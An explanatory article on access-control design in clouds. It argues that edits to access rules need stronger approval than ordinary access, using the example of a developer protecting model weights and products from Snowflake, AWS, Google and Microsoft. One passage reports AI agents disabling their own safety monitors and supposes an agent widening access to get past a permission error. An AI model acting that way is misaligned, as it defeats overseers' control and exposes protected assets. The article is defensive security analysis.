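# Requiring stronger approval for changes to access rules than for ordinary access

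## What access rules are, and why changing them is a separate power

An access rule is a setting that specifies who may do what to which asset, and on what conditions. A company that keeps its data and software in a cloud (computers it rents from a provider such as Google or Amazon) depends on many such rules. One rule might let the payroll team read salary files, while another lets an engineer restart a server only after a colleague has agreed. Administrators edit the rules as staff and projects change. This power is separate from ordinary access, which means using an asset, or getting a time-limited grant to use it, under the existing rules. Supporters of stronger approval want changes to the rules to require the agreement of more people than ordinary access does.

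A hypothetical AI developer keeps the weights of its best model, the learned numbers that make up the model, in a cloud storage area called the weights store. Nobody at the company has standing permission to read it. A researcher who needs the weights must file a request with a reason, and a second person from a short list of approvers must agree. The researcher can then read the store for four hours. The cloud enforces these rules, so a researcher cannot read the weights without the second person's approval. But the policy that requires this approval and sets the four-hour limit is itself a setting, and one administrator can edit it without asking anyone.

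### How a cloud decides a request

Suppose the researcher has her grant and tries to open a file in the weights store. The cloud must first identify her, using an identity provider, the system that holds the company's user accounts and checks their logins. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, calls this step authentication and separates it from authorization, the decision whether this particular person may do this particular thing.

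Authorization depends on a few linked objects. In Google Cloud's version, a permission is the right to do one small thing, such as list a company's projects, and a role is a bundle of permissions. An allow policy sits on the asset and pairs roles with identities, which may be people, groups or programs. When the researcher's request arrives, the software looks in the policy on the weights store for her name beside a role that includes reading. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), also lets customers attach policies to the identity that makes the request, and its documentation sets out the logic of the checks. The starting answer is no, some policy has to allow the request explicitly, and a single explicit denial anywhere beats every allowance. (The exception to the starting answer is the account's root user, a master login with full access.)

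Policies are also inherited. A Google Cloud customer arranges assets in a tree, with the organization at the root, folders and projects below it, and individual assets at the bottom. An allow policy set at any point in the tree applies to everything below that point, so the permissions on the weights store combine its own policy with every policy above it. An administrator can grant access to the store by editing the policy on a folder two levels up, without mentioning the weights.

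Finally, the system writes a log entry if the company has turned on logging for that kind of request. The fields in Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit* include the asset, the permission the request needed and whether the check granted it. The check uses the policy as it stands at that moment, regardless of who wrote it, when they wrote it or whether anyone else agreed to it.

### Using access, granting it, and changing the rule

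Reading a file in the store is using access. Getting the four-hour permission is a separate act, and the big cloud providers have tools for it. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes one in which a company sets up an "entitlement", which lists who may ask, which roles they can get, how long a grant can last, whether they must give a reason, and who (if anyone) must approve. The researcher asks, an approver agrees, and the tool adds her to the policy with an expiry time and later removes her. A request that nobody answers within 24 hours lapses.

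That entitlement can itself be changed, and Google Cloud's *View, update, and delete entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* explains how. The administrator of the weights store could change the access rules by raising the four-hour limit to a full day, removing the approval requirement, or adding a friend to the list of approvers. The administrator could also change them without editing the entitlement, by adding a line to the store's own policy that lets someone read the weights permanently.

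The line between granting access and changing a rule is less clear than the names suggest, because both involve editing the same policy. Google's tool grants access by adding entries to that policy and later removing them. When an administrator gives a colleague a permanent role, most offices would call it "giving her access", but Google Cloud's *Authorization and access control* describes it as editing the allow policy. An edit counts as granting access if it stays within limits that someone set beforehand, and as changing a rule if it does not. A four-hour entry that an approver has agreed to is therefore ordinary access, while a permanent entry that an administrator types in by hand is an access-rule change.

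Changes to access rules also include edits to the list of approvers and to the systems that enforce the rules, including the identity provider. Even a password reset can have the same effect as a rule change. AWS (2026) added an emailed one-time code to its approval product so that administrators of the identity system could not reset an approver's credentials and vote in the approver's place.

### One edit, forty people

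Now suppose the developer's 40-person evaluation team is tired of filing requests. The administrator adds one line to the policy on the weights store, giving the whole team the reader role with no expiry. No approver gets a message, because nobody has requested a grant. Once the change takes effect, possibly after a short delay, any of the 40 can copy the weights alone at any hour.

The *effective bar* for a given access is the smallest number of people who can obtain it by any route, including changing the rules. Before the edit, the rules required two people, but the effective bar was already one, because the administrator could have made this edit alone on any day since the store opened, and for any beneficiary. The exemption gave 40 more people the same ability to obtain access alone.

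Unlike the researcher's grant, which ends after four hours whether or not anybody remembers it, the exemption lasts until someone removes it. Nobody has a particular reason to remove it, because everything works for the evaluation team. A time limit on the administrator's own rights wouldn't help much, because a policy edit made in the first ten minutes of a four-hour limit would still be in force when the four hours were up.

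The exemption also reaches further than the grant, which covers one person and one store. It covers the 40 people now in the group, and that number can change because whoever manages the group's membership can now give others read access to the weights without changing the policy. If the administrator had put the same line on a folder, it would have opened everything in the folder as well.

An outage at Google on June 12, 2025 showed how far a policy change can reach. Google had inserted a policy change with blank fields into the database behind Service Control, a component that checks whether requests to its cloud are authorized. The data was copied worldwide "within seconds", according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). The resulting outage lasted from 10:51 a.m. to 6:18 p.m. Pacific time, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. The comparison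 with access rules is imperfect because the policy concerned usage quotas, not who may read what, and it caused the outage by triggering a bug in code that Google had released two weeks earlier. Still, an ordinary grant of access to one researcher could not go wrong in a comparable way.

The difference that matters most for catching misuse is how later use looks. Say a security reviewer goes through the logs six months after the exemption. The edit itself leaves a good record at first. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* puts permission changes in a class of entries that customers cannot disable, and the specimen entry in Google Cloud's *Understanding audit logs* has the editor's email address, the time, the role and the recipient. (In that specimen the same placeholder address appears as editor and as recipient. Read literally, a user has given himself the role that opens the private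 logs, and the entry carries the mild severity label "notice".)

The default logs cover reads much less fully than changes to access rules. Google leaves the logging of data reads off by default for almost all its services, because the logs can grow very large. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, its storage service by default logs an edit to a store's policy but not a read of a file inside. The default history goes back only 90 days (AWS, *Working with CloudTrail event history*). So on AWS, the reviewer would find no entry for the edit after six months unless the developer had arranged to keep a longer copy, even though the exemption would still be in effect.

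If the developer did switch on read logging, the reviewer may find hundreds of reads, each with an employee's name, the weights store and a value showing that the check granted the request. These entries are accurate, because the policy at the time authorized the reads. A four-hour grant is recorded with a reason and the approver's name, so the reviewer can judge whether the reason was good. To judge the exemption, she has to go back to the one edit that created it and find out why the administrator made it, but she would see nothing in the read entries to prompt her to do so.

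These are tendencies, and there are many exceptions. For example, removing a former employee from a group is a harmless access-rule change. A four-hour grant over an entire organization is ordinary access, but it lasts long enough for someone to copy a model.

### Approval, guardrails and the emergency route

*Multi-party approval* is a technical control that blocks an action until a set number of authorized people approve it. In the M-of-N form, any M of the N named approvers are enough, such as two out of five. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* describes approval teams as "self-protecting", meaning that an administrator needs the team's approval to change its members or its threshold.

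An *organization-level guardrail* is a limit set at the top of a cloud organization that administrators lower down cannot exceed or remove. If a guardrail denied reads of the weights store to everyone outside a fixed list, the line allowing the 40 evaluators to read it would have no effect, because an explicit denial overrides any allowance. Whoever can edit the guardrail has the same power to change access rules, one level up.

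*Break-glass access*, named after fire alarms, is an emergency route past normal approval, for instance when the approval system itself is broken. Barrett and colleagues advise companies to restrict it to very few people, monitor every use and test it regularly. It is only useful if it can bypass the other controls, so it needs to be guarded as closely as they are.

### Who might misuse the power

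Requiring stronger approval for changes to access rules does little to stop people whose ordinary access is already too broad. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the case of Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer who downloaded gigabytes of his employer's confidential data in December 2020 and then demanded nearly $2 million for its return. Sharp's credentials already gave him access to the data, so he didn't need to change an access rule to get it. He did change the company's log retention policies to hide what he had done, which is a reason to protect logging settings too.

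An outsider with a stolen administrator account can do whatever the administrator can, and the two look alike in the log. Sharp exploited this by planting news stories in which an unknown hacker had seized the top-level login to the company's AWS accounts.

A chief executive who wants a private copy of the weights can tell the administrator to edit the access rules rather than doing it personally. Barrett and colleagues describe a milder form of the same pressure, in which an engineer hesitates to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from "someone standing over their desk". They advise making sure that people can say no before building an approval system, since otherwise the system is of little use.

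AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, are a newer worry. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. The company had not determined whether they were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade oversight, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent with administrative rights over the weights store could add the line for the 40 evaluators during an unrelated task, to get past a permission error.

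An AI tool might have those rights only because the person who started it does. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that engineers in two incidents didn't need a second person's approval before making changes. Amazon denies that the second incident affected AWS and attributes the first to a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It later added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

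According to Amazon, that outage was an honest mistake, and honest mistakes are probably the most common reason access rules go wrong. The administrator of the weights store may have meant to exempt a group of four and picked the wrong name from a menu. A second person reviewing the change has a fair chance of catching that, but may be no help against an order from the chief executive.

There is therefore a good case for some protection on the power to edit access rules, but people disagree about how much. Barrett and colleagues expect that authorization policy will plausibly become one of the most security-sensitive pieces of configuration a company has. If one administrator can rewrite the policy alone, that administrator can bypass the two-person rule on the weights store, and so can anyone able to command, deceive or impersonate them. But a company that requires four signatures on every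 edit also needs four to give a new hire access to the payroll files, or to undo a bad change at three in the morning. The open questions are how high the bar for rule changes should be, which changes it should cover, and who should hold the approvals when the person requesting the edit may be the approvers' own boss.

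## The case for a higher bar, and how multi-party approval enforces it

How high the bar for rule changes should be is partly a matter of arithmetic. In the running example, getting into the weights store the ordinary way takes two people, the researcher who asks and the approver who agrees. Call that number *a*, counting everyone who has to take part, including the requester. Let *r* be the number of people it takes to change the access rule, and *q* the number it takes to change the approver list, including how many approvals it demands. The effective bar is the smallest of the three:

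effective bar = min(*a*, *r*, *q*)

At the hypothetical developer, *a* is 2, but one administrator can edit the rule (*r* = 1) and one can edit the approver list (*q* = 1), so the minimum of the three is 1.

### Counting the people on each route

Suppose the security team spots the problem and requires a second person for every edit to the store's policy. The numbers are then 2, 2 and 1, and the bar is still one, because it reaches two only when all three numbers do. The administrator can no longer exempt the evaluators without a second person, but can still add a second account that they control to the approver list and use it to approve an ordinary request for the weights.

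After that, raising only one of the approval requirements doesn't increase the number of people needed to get the weights. If a company requires three people to approve every read of the weights but only two to change the policy, two people can rewrite the policy to give themselves access. If it requires three people for rule changes but only two to open the store, two people can still read the weights directly.

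The formula is valid only if whoever controls a route can finish the job without further help. For *q*, this means that editing the list must include the power to lower the number of approvals or add a fake approver. If the administrator can only swap one real employee for another, the job still takes two people, although the second can now be a friend. The formula doesn't reflect that difference because it includes only the number of people needed, not their relationship to each other.

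It also has three terms only because the example has three routes. A real cloud has more, such as resetting an approver's password or adding someone to a group that already has access, and each adds a term. An extra term can lower the minimum but never raise it, so a company that forgets a route may think it is safer than it is.

The formula does establish that *r* and *q* should each be at least as high as *a*. *Multi-party Approval*, from the cloud data company Snowflake, similarly recommends that customers make the requirements for changing the approval scheme "at least as strong as your other rules".

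The requirement is stricter when one approver list covers several assets. For example, one list might cover both the payroll files, which take two people to open, and the weights store, which now takes three. If two people can change the list, two people can get the weights, so *q* has to match the highest number required for any asset the list covers. Changing the list then takes more people than opening the payroll files, so some of what looks like a demand for extra approval only matches the requirement for the most sensitive asset.

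### The case for going beyond parity

Requiring strictly more people for a rule change needs a different argument. The formula treats access to the weights as all or nothing, but a four-hour read for one researcher and a permanent exemption for the 40 evaluators are different outcomes. Nobody can obtain the exemption through ordinary requests, since each grant covers one person and expires, so *a* drops out and the bar for the exemption is min(*r*, *q*). If the company thinks a four-hour read is serious enough to need two people, and the exemption is worse, it is hard to see why two should be enough for the exemption.

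Person-hours of access are a crude measure of how much worse the mistaken exemption is than the mistaken grant. The grant gives four person-hours. Over six months, the exemption gives 40 people about 4,380 hours each, or roughly 175,000 person-hours, nearly 44,000 times as much. A mistaken exemption is also harder to spot in the logs than a mistaken grant, so any scrutiny it gets will probably come before it takes effect.

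Comparing person-hours overstates the difference for theft, because four hours is long enough to copy the weights and a thief needs only one copy. Two employees who have agreed to steal the weights can file an ordinary request and approve it, so a three-person requirement on rule changes won't slow them down.

The third person helps when two honest people would otherwise approve an exemption by mistake. That exemption would let each of the 40 evaluators take the weights without a partner, and so could an outsider who stole any one of their accounts. The third person also helps when a dishonest administrator describes an exemption misleadingly to a trusting colleague. The extra approval therefore protects mainly against error and deception, and much less against collusion.

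A third person might not catch the mistake. If each approver independently missed one bad change in ten, a single approver would let through 10 of every 100 bad changes and a pair would let through one. But the approvers all read the same justification from the same requester, and someone who knows that a colleague must also agree may look less carefully, so the real gain could be far smaller than tenfold. Some of these problems also have more direct remedies. An expiry date limits how long an exemption lasts, and an alert when somebody first uses it makes it more visible. A company that has both has less need for another approver.

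Some rule changes only take access away. Removing a former employee from the weights store's policy doesn't give anyone a route to the weights, so the formula doesn't require a second person to approve it. The arguments that a rule change can last a long time and affect many people don't apply either. Any change that could let somebody in must have at least parity with ordinary access, and whether to require more is a judgment that depends on how many people the change lets in and for how long.

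### Earlier versions of the idea

Computer scientists had worked out most of this argument by 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and no single accident, trick or betrayal will open it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples.

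That principle concerns opening the lock, but the paper also discusses who can change the lock. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could read file X, one has to check whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, can change who may change that, and so on upwards. The effective bar expresses the answer as a number.

The paper describes two ways to end the chain of questions about who may change an authorization. Under "self control", each authorization includes a statement of who may change it. Under "hierarchical control", another authorization governs each one, forming a tree with a system administrator at the top. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the tree resembled the way many organizations work but objected that it left nobody to check the people at the top.

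The remedy they discussed was the "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before getting access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment". When somebody tried to edit an access list, a prescript might record the editor's name, hold the change for a day, or hold it until a second person attempted the same change, which they called a "buddy" system. They mentioned using prescripts for everyday access only as a possible extension. Under the buddy system, one authorized user could read the file, but it took two people to change who could read it, so *r* was already higher than *a*. They only sketched the idea and noted that nobody had developed it very far.

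In a 1987 comparison of commercial and military security, David Clark and David Wilson proposed dividing the power between people instead of requiring several people to exercise it together. In their model, whoever may change the list of people who can run a program on protected data may not run that program. At the weights store, an administrator who can edit the policy could therefore never have read access under it, and would need a partner to benefit from an edit. That would make *r* equal to two without any approval step, provided the administrator can't create a fake account to act as the partner.

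Banks have a form of multi-party approval with named posts. Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, has left-hand and right-hand security officers for its Alliance software. Bottomline, a payments software company, notes that Swift's 2026 security controls include guidance on emergency accounts connected with these officers. Swift also has SwiftNet security officers. *Online Operations Manager PKI Management*, a Swift training course, covers the access roles that enforce the "4-eyes principle" (review by a second person) for SwiftNet security officers and the minimum number of them that Swift registers at each institution.

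Adding an officer also involves a party outside the bank. According to Swift, an existing SwiftNet officer grants the role and signs the registration with a code card, and Swift then confirms the request and sends the new officer a card. The left and right roles provide a two-person check only if a bank assigns them to different people, and a user's profile on Swift's website can carry either role or both.

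NIST, the US standards agency, includes similar requirements in its general catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. One entry requires two authorized people to approve privileged commands or other actions the organization chooses. A second covers changes to the system, which should not happen "unless two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both people need enough expertise to judge whether the change is correct, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. The organization chooses which parts of the system this second entry covers, so it applies to access rules only if the organization lists them.

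A third entry, for systems with mandatory access control (rules that individual users can't override), resembles Clark and Wilson. It bars people who have access to information from changing the rules that govern it, though an organization can exempt named users.

NIST also uses the argument from wide reach to justify limiting who can change a live system. A change "may have far-reaching effects" on the work the system supports, and developers don't always know what depends on what. But both dual-authorization entries require two people, so NIST's text supports requiring the same number of approvers and doesn't explicitly support adding a third.

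### How Snowflake blocks a change until others agree

Snowflake built multi-party approval into its platform and made it generally available on August 4, 2026, according to Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026). Suppose an administrator tries to give a colleague ACCOUNTADMIN, the role needed to configure the approval scheme. Snowflake blocks her SQL command and returns an error message with a request number. She must then add a business justification, after which the request becomes "pending" and the approvers get an email.

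Each approver logs in to Snowflake's web console, reads the request and votes. A single rejection ends it, whatever the others think. The company decides how many approvals a request needs, from one to 20 with a default of two, and how long it stays open, from one day to 14 with a default of three. (By default a requester who is also an approver can vote for her own request, so two approvals may mean two people or three.)

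Even then, Snowflake doesn't carry out the change. The administrator has to re-enter exactly the same command within three days, and Snowflake checks it against the approved one before running it. The check stops her from getting approval for a harmless command and then running a different one. Having to re-enter the command also gives her a chance to drop a change that no longer makes sense. But the check compares text, and the same command can have different effects on different days. A command that grants one role to another affects everyone who holds the second role when it runs, which may be more people than the approvers expected.

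Every Snowflake policy must contain a rule that protects the approval scheme. Anyone who wants to change the policy or its approvers, or to detach the policy from the account, needs approval under the current rules. Snowflake thus answers the O'Hara question by requiring approval for changes to the list of approvers from people already on it. The rule also covers the settings that connect Snowflake to a company's single sign-on system, because whoever controls those settings can decide who logs in as an approver.

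Snowflake makes this rule compulsory but lets the customer decide how strong it is. A sample policy in Snowflake's *CREATE MULTI PARTY APPROVAL POLICY* protects the approval scheme less strongly than it protects encryption keys and network policies. The rule for keys and network policies needs approval from all three administrators on its list, and requesters can't approve their own requests, so the requester has to be a fourth person. The rule protecting the scheme lists two administrators and keeps the default settings, so it needs only two people.

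Those two could remove the four-person rule and then change the keys. The effective bar is therefore min(4, 2), or 2, which falls short of Snowflake's advice to protect the scheme at least as strongly as everything else. The sample illustrates the syntax and may not be meant as a recommendation, but customers do copy samples. A shorter sample on the same page contains only the compulsory rule, which protects the approval scheme itself but doesn't require approval for anything else.

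Customers choose what else to protect from a fixed menu, which has 13 operations including the compulsory one. Many are access-rule changes:

- granting or revoking privileged roles;
- changing the rules for passwords, sessions and network connections;
- changing the integrations through which other software signs in or manages accounts.

Another entry covers turning off a user's multi-factor authentication (the second proof of identity at login) or resetting a password, either of which could help an attacker pose as that user. The menu also includes the guardrail settings for Cortex, Snowflake's AI service, so a company can stop a single administrator from loosening them. The last two entries cover the customer's own encryption keys and how long Snowflake keeps old versions of data.

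The menu has no entry for giving a team permission to read an ordinary table, and its entry on role grants covers only privileged roles and powers such as managing other people's grants. If the developer kept its evaluation results in Snowflake, one administrator could presumably still give all 40 evaluators access to a table without anyone else's approval. The feature limits who can become a powerful administrator more than it limits what existing administrators do with individual tables.

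Snowflake protects the approvers' own accounts more thoroughly. An administrator who can't outvote an approver might try to delete the approver's account or take it over, so Snowflake blocks deletion while the person is an approver in an active policy. An administrator also needs multi-party approval to use SQL to reset an approver's password, change their login name or email address, or turn off their multi-factor authentication. A company's central directory can't rename or remove an approver. Approvers must have multi-factor authentication and a validated email address, and they can't be service accounts, which software uses to log in. An AI agent running under a service account could therefore file requests but not vote on them.

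Snowflake presents this as a defense against ransomware. An attacker with one stolen administrator account could otherwise turn off multi-factor authentication or deactivate the encryption keys and lock the company out of its own data. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Snowflake gives no figures on attacks the feature has stopped, and its documentation describes only how the product should behave.

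### The Amazon, Google and Microsoft versions

Three larger companies offer similar features. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* describes one that protects a short list of operations in AWS's backup and payment services. Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* covers Google Workspace, a suite of email, calendar and document tools. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* covers Intune, which companies use to manage employees' devices and apps. In all three, a request expires if nobody answers it.

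| Product | Who must agree | When an unanswered request lapses | After approval | Changing the scheme itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake | 1 to 20 approvals, default 2 | After 1 to 14 days, default 3 | Requester reruns the identical command | Needs approval under a compulsory rule |
| AWS | M of the team's N approvers | After 24 hours | AWS runs the operation automatically | Needs the team's approval |
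| Google Workspace | One qualified reviewer | After 3 days | Google makes the change automatically | A super administrator can switch the feature off |
| Microsoft Intune | One other administrator from the approver group | After 3 days | Requester selects "Complete" | A second administrator must approve a new access policy |

At AWS, an administrator creates the approval team, sets the threshold and invites the members. The team's self-protection begins only when every invited person has accepted, so a single administrator still chooses the first members and can fill the team with friends before the protection starts.

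Self-protection alone would leave another gap, because an administrator who couldn't change the team might disconnect it from whatever it guards. AWS prevents this by making detachment of a team from a backup vault a protected operation. In the formula's terms, AWS protects both *q* (who is on the team) and *r* (whether the vault needs the team's approval at all).

AWS also treats a missing response as a rejection. If a team needs two approvals out of five, two approvers can still pass a request while the other three are away, but a request that an attacker files on a public holiday fails if nobody responds. When a team approves a request, AWS runs the operation with the requester's own permissions, so approval can't give people powers they didn't already have.

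In April 2026 AWS extended the feature to root certificate imports, which are a lot like changes to access rules. Customers of its payment cryptography service can now require two or more people to approve such an import, even if the requester already has permission to make it (AWS, 2026). A root certificate determines which keys the service will trust in later exchanges, so one bad import could affect many keys. Other key imports aren't on AWS's list of protected operations and don't need the team's approval. A company with a great deal of experience running clouds has offered stronger approval for the change that governs later exchanges than for the routine operation, but its choice doesn't tell us whether the design prevents fraud.

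The other products similarly require a second person mostly for changes to settings, while an employee who already has access to a file can still open it alone. If *a* is 1, the formula gives no reason to make *r* higher than 1. So a customer that turns these features on for such settings is implicitly relying on the other argument, that a change to the settings has wider effects than a single use.

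In Google's example, a super administrator, the most powerful kind in Workspace, tries to turn off mandatory two-step verification. A reviewer gets an email and sees the current setting beside the proposed one, which makes it harder for the requester to misdescribe the change. Since June 2025, reviewers have needed the power to make the same change themselves. According to Google's *Introducing more granular controls for multi-party approvals for sensitive admin actions* (2025), this requirement is meant to prevent approvals from people whose own permissions are inadequate. As a side effect, reviewers come from the same small group of administrators as requesters.

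The feature is off by default, and its weak point is that super administrators can turn it on or off, for the whole organization or for individual settings. Google's instructions for turning it off don't include a second approval. If none is required, *q* is 1 for every setting the feature protects, and the formula gives an effective bar of 1 for a super administrator who wants to get around it. The feature would still catch honest mistakes, and might stop an intruder using the account of an administrator with fewer privileges.

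Intune protects itself better. A new access policy takes effect only after a second administrator approves it and the first returns to select "Complete". Companies can also require approval for changes to administrators' roles and to the access policies themselves. Nobody can approve their own request, not even Global Administrators, who hold Microsoft's most powerful role. However, Intune draws its approvers from a security group, so *q* is no higher than the number of people it takes to add somebody to that group.

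### A stronger sign-in in place of a second person

Microsoft also has a feature that makes rule changes harder without involving anybody else. Its identity provider, Entra, lets a company add an extra sign-in requirement to particular permissions, which are then called "protected actions". One such permission is editing Conditional Access policies, which set the conditions under which employees can log in. In an example from Microsoft, an administrator who has already signed in can't edit one of these policies until she signs in again with a security key, a small physical device. She can then make any change she likes.

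This doesn't change the formula's result, because *r* is still 1, but it does change who that one person can be. Someone in another country who has stolen the administrator's password probably doesn't have the key. The honest administrator loses a few seconds, and can still undo a bad change at three in the morning without waking a colleague.

A second sign-in with the key doesn't stop a dishonest administrator, or one acting on the chief executive's orders, because both have the key. It also doesn't catch mistakes, such as picking the wrong group from a menu, because only the person making the change looks at it. It may not always stop outside attackers either. An administrator who met the requirement earlier in a session may not be prompted again, so an intruder who takes over that session might be able to edit the policy without touching the key.

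## The case for fixed limits above most administrators

An extra approver and a second sign-in both apply when somebody edits a rule. Some security teams would rather decide in advance which edits most administrators can never make. In their view, a company needs only a few such limits, which most administrators can't change. Each team can then edit its own rules within those limits without a second approval, because the company has already blocked the mistakes it considers unacceptable.

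A second approver has to read every request, and may be tired, misled or afraid of the person asking. A fixed limit applies equally to a stolen administrator account, an AI agent trying to get past a permission error, and an administrator following the chief executive's orders. It also adds no work to routine changes, such as giving a new hire access to the payroll files.

AWS now sets such limits by default for some customers. According to AWS's *Best practices for the management account*, organizations that customers create through its web console after July 10, 2026 automatically get a policy that prevents the accounts inside them from leaving the organization or closing themselves. AWS calls these defaults "intentionally lightweight". The ban on leaving also protects the organization's other limits, because an account that leaves is no longer subject to any of them.

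### How a service control policy works

Large AWS customers divide their cloud into accounts, each with its own assets, users and administrators. A company can join its accounts into an organization, sort them into groups called organizational units, and manage them all from one *management account*; the others are called member accounts. A *service control policy*, or SCP, is a limit the company attaches to the root of the organization, to a unit or to a single account.

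An SCP limits permissions but doesn't grant any. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* defines a user's effective permissions as those allowed by both the organization's SCPs and the ordinary policies. If the SCPs allow storage and databases, and an engineer's own policy allows storage and email, she can use only storage. SCPs apply even to a member account's root user, its master login.

AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that an action is possible in an account only if an SCP allows it at every level, from the root through each unit to the account. An explicit denial at any of these levels blocks it. AWS attaches the FullAWSAccess policy at every level by default so that nothing breaks when a company turns on SCPs. The company can then add denials where it wants them.

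SCPs can restrict many accounts at once, which makes them useful but also dangerous to edit. If someone removes FullAWSAccess from the root without replacing it, every member account loses access to everything. AWS strongly recommends trying a policy on a few accounts before attaching it to the root.

### One policy on the weights store

Suppose the hypothetical developer keeps its weights store in a separate AWS account, inside a unit called Research. The security team wants only one role, WeightsRuleEditor, to be able to change the store's permissions. It attaches an SCP to Research with this statement:

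```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["s3:PutBucketPolicy",
             "s3:DeleteBucketPolicy",
             "s3:PutBucketAcl"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::weights-store",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnNotLike": {
      "aws:PrincipalARN":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/WeightsRuleEditor"
    }
  }
}
```

The three actions replace the store's policy, delete it, or change the store's older style of access list. A complete version would list a few more actions. The condition limits the denial to callers who are not using the named role. AWS publishes policies with the same structure, including one in *Elective controls with preventive behavior* that stops everyone outside a list of exempt roles from changing a storage area's encryption settings.

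The administrator tries to add the line that lets all 40 evaluators read the weights. Her own permissions cover the whole account, and FullAWSAccess allows the request at the root, at Research and at the account. But the denial covers both the action and the store, and she is not using WeightsRuleEditor, so AWS refuses the request.

A member of the security team then assumes the WeightsRuleEditor role and sends the same edit. The condition no longer holds, so the denial doesn't apply. The SCP doesn't grant him permission, though, and the edit succeeds only because the role's own policy permits changes to the store.

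The statement does what the security team asked for, but it doesn't yet protect the weights. The administrator can leave the store's policy alone and attach a read permission to the evaluators' own roles, which works just as well within one account. To block this, the team needs another denial that stops anyone from reading the store except through the role that the approval tool hands out. The administrator could also add herself to the people allowed to take on either of the special roles, so the SCP has to protect those roles too. AWS suggests a similar policy, which stops people from deleting a role that central administrators rely on.

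The developer's SCPs also don't apply to someone from another company's AWS organization, even if the store's policy gives that person access. A resource control policy covers that case because it limits what anyone can do to an asset, instead of what a user can do.

Even with all these gaps closed, one person can still exempt the evaluators if they can take on the WeightsRuleEditor role without anyone else's approval. The guardrail still helps because it reduces the number of people who could do this from every administrator of the account to a few, which gives an intruder fewer accounts to target. To raise the number of people needed, the company can require approval before anyone takes on the role, or it can remove the exception so that any change to the store's permissions first needs a change to the guardrail.

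Google and Microsoft have their own versions of these limits. Sonrai Security's *AWS Service Control Policies (SCPs)* points readers who use several clouds to Google's Organization Policy and Microsoft's Azure Policy, but both mainly restrict how customers configure assets. For example, a Google organization policy can stop administrators from granting roles to people outside the company. Google's deny policies are closer to the worked example because they block named permissions for chosen people regardless of their roles, and they allow exceptions. Azure Policy can refuse a change that would break a rule, based mainly on the proposed setting rather than on who proposes it. Azure's deny assignments do block actions by person, but customers have generally created them through Microsoft's deployment tools rather than directly. Neither cloud has an exact equivalent of AWS's management account,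 but a sufficiently senior administrator can change the limits in both.

### The account that SCPs do not bind

SCPs don't restrict users and roles in the management account. People in that account can also edit an SCP, detach it, or turn off the whole feature. Turning it off detaches every SCP in the organization, and someone has to reattach each one by hand after turning it back on. AWS notes that the management account can also remove a member account from the organization, which frees that account from its guardrails without any change to a policy.

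Without further controls, one person with full rights in the management account could still act alone to detach the denial from Research and then add the 40 evaluators to the weights store. Adding them requires access to the weights account, but by default AWS gives the management account an administrator role in each account it creates.

The exemption is useful when a mistaken SCP locks every member account out of everything, because somebody in the management account can still log in and undo it.

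AWS advises companies to keep the management account small. It says they should store their assets elsewhere, let in only people who need to change the organization, and check every month or quarter who holds the account's email address, password, second login factor and phone number. AWS also recommends letting a member account edit SCPs, and suggests the team that runs the security accounts as a candidate for the job. Tenable's configuration check *2.1.5 Ensure delegated admin manages AWS Organizations policies* tests whether a company has delegated this work.

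Delegation has an advantage because SCPs bind the member account that receives the power. A company can therefore protect its SCPs by writing one that stops everyone in that account from editing them except through one role. But the management account keeps all its power, so delegation creates a second place from which someone can change the guardrails. The gain comes from giving people fewer reasons to log in to the management account.

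### Who approves an edit to the guardrail

AWS doesn't let customers put guardrail edits behind its own multi-party approval, which would be the obvious remedy. In May 2026, the list of operations that customers could protect this way had seven entries, four for backup vaults and three for payment keys. None of them creates, edits or detaches an SCP. AWS doesn't appear to have added one that does since then, and the latest integration seems to be the one for payment keys, announced on April 30. This is odd because multi-party approval is a feature of AWS Organizations, the service that holds the SCPs.

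One possible reason is that AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that can't wait, and undoing an SCP that has locked out the whole company is among the most urgent edits. An urgent repair can look the same as a malicious edit, since both remove a denial. I think break-glass access should solve this problem, which doesn't justify leaving every guardrail edit open to one person.

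Companies fill the gap with the tools programmers use to review code. AWS describes how Moeve, a Spanish energy company formerly called Cepsa, does this across more than 300 accounts. Moeve's central cloud team used to review and apply every SCP change by hand while other teams waited. Now the SCPs are text files in a shared repository. Somebody proposes an edit, a colleague reviews it, and the edit then needs a separate manual approval. An automated pipeline applies the approved change using a role that can do nothing else, so no one person can both authorize an edit and put it into effect.

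By August 2026, manual SCP changes through the AWS console had fallen to zero, along with the errors they used to cause. The post, by staff of AWS, Moeve and a contractor, doesn't report how many bad edits reviewers caught, so it is better evidence that the process is workable than that it stops misuse. Moeve also keeps a break-glass role for the management account, protected by multi-factor authentication. Using the role alerts the security team but, as far as the post describes, doesn't require a second person. If so, one person can still edit a guardrail, and Moeve relies on the alert to protect against a lone insider.

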